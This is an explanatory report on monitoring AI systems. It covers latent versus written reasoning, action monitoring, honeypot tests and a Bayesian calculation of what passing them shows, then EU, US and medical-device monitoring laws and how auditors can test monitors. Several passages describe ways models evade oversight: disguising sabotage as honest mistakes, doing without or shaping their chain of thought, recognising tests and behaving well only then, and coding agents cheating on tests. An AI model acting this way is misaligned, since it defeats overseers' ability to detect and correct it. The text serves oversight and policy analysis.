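Experts disagree about whether developers will replace written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model passes its internal state from one step to the next without turning it into words. One reason to expect this is efficiency. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while an internal state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, so a model that didn't have to put every step into words might reason faster or better.

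But developers also have practical reasons to keep reasoning in text. Models learn from huge amounts of it, engineers can read it to find faults, and agents already use it for notes and messages. The dispute depends on whether developers will accept what Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax", meaning somewhat weaker or more expensive models in return for readable reasoning. They are more likely to accept it if it is small or if their competitors do too.

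Oversight could weaken even if models still write out a chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that frontier models can increasingly do without written reasoning, or rely on it less, without becoming less capable. Charnock and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. A developer could therefore keep the same architecture and still leave a monitor with much less reasoning to read.

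#### Monitoring actions alone

If a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, overseers can still watch what it does. The argument is that a model has to act to cause harm, and an action such as deleting a database is visible whatever the model was thinking. Developers can also add control measures that block or undo suspicious actions, or ask the model to try again. If a model sabotages one attempt in ten, the monitor always notices, and attempts are independent, then the first attempt and the retry will both be sabotaged 1% of the time.

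The argument against relying on control measures is that some sabotage looks like ordinary work. If a model plants a security flaw that resembles an honest mistake, the monitor won't trigger another attempt. Even with the two simple hacks in the OpenAI experiment described earlier, a monitor that read only actions and outputs missed many instances that the chain of thought revealed. *Loss of Oversight* treats action monitoring as a minimum that works when harmful actions are obvious but is insufficient on its own. If control measures are enough, a developer can use a model whose motives are uncertain. Otherwise, the developer needs good evidence that the model is safe before deploying it.

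#### Staged tests

Some of that evidence comes from honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. Supporters can point out that such chances may be too rare or dangerous to study in real use, and that a model that misbehaves in a honeypot has at least shown that it can. Sceptics can reply that a model may behave well because it recognises the test, or misbehave because an artificial scenario seems to encourage it.

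A calculation shows how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. Suppose a tester initially gives a model a 10% chance of being misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned model takes the bait 80% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and never when it does, and that a well-behaved model takes it by mistake 5% of the time.

| | Tester's estimate after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
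| Misaligned model never recognises the test | 2.3% | 64% |
| Misaligned model recognises it 90% of the time | 9.7% | 15% |

If a model often recognizes honeypots as tests, a pass hardly changes the estimate. Honeypots are therefore most useful when the tester has separate evidence that the model did not recognize the test.

Experts also disagree about whether training a model to be honest, for example by teaching it to confess misbehaviour, would make it honest in deployment or only in situations that resemble its training.

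### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most models that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret and override outputs, stop the system, and remain aware that they may trust it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

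Article 72 covers post-market monitoring, meaning monitoring after a product goes on sale or into service. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner for deaths and some other cases.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Software development isn't on the list, so the duties would not normally apply to a coding agent that cheats on its tests.

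American states have focused on the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires them to assess and report catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who found that no public document names who carries out these duties. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, so that the evidence doesn't come only from the company.

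Medical-device law has required monitoring for much longer. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must actively gather data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if repeated. The FDA can also order surveillance studies for some moderate- and high-risk devices. Reporting rules work best when someone can connect an injury to the device, but if a classifier misses a case of pneumonia, the doctor may see only a late diagnosis.

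### Comparing the duties with existing methods

| Duty | What an organisation can measure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Track performance (EU AI Act, device rules) | Changes in inputs, missing data, accuracy on labelled cases | Current accuracy while labels are missing |
| Provide effective human oversight (EU AI Act) | How often reviewers catch planted errors | How often they catch natural errors when nobody knows the answer |
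| Report serious incidents (EU AI Act, device rules) | Time from discovery to report | Incidents that nobody noticed or linked to the system |
| Undergo independent audits (Illinois) | Which activity the monitors cover, and recall on planted attacks | Recall on attacks unlike the planted ones |

Some validated methods exist for monitoring AI in use. Rao and colleagues call them "nascent", and an organisation with a steady supply of labels can track a system's error rate with a known chance of false alarms. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) therefore goes too far in reading the NIST report as showing that no such methods exist. Validated methods are most lacking for generative systems, where a correct answer may be hard to define. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

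The EU articles mostly require processes, not levels of performance. Article 72 doesn't set a minimum recall or a maximum loss of accuracy, so a provider could follow a documented plan and still miss most failures. This flexibility makes sense, because an error rate that is acceptable for a credit model may be too high for a medical one. But it means a regulator needs to examine the plan's measurements, not just confirm that the plan exists.

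Human oversight may be the hardest duty to verify. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, argues that people stay skilled enough to oversee AI by practising work that AI is now taking over. An employer could check whether reviewers still have that skill by regularly giving them cases to decide without AI. Reviewers also tend to accept the explanation that an agent supplies with its code, according to Help Net Security. A signed approval therefore does not show that the reviewer judged the code independently.

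An independent auditor could test a company's monitoring as well as check its paperwork. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending agent traffic through the live monitoring system to see whether the system detects it. If a monitor caught every one of 59 independent planted attacks, an auditor could be 95% confident that its recall for attacks of that kind was above 95%. The auditor would have to repeat the test when the company changed its models, because a monitor tuned to the old model may misclassify the new one's activity.

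The EU's 15-day limit for reporting an incident normally runs from when someone becomes aware of it, so a low count of reports, like a low count of published incidents, may only reflect weak monitoring. A regulator needs the results of planted tests to tell whether incidents are rare or going unnoticed.
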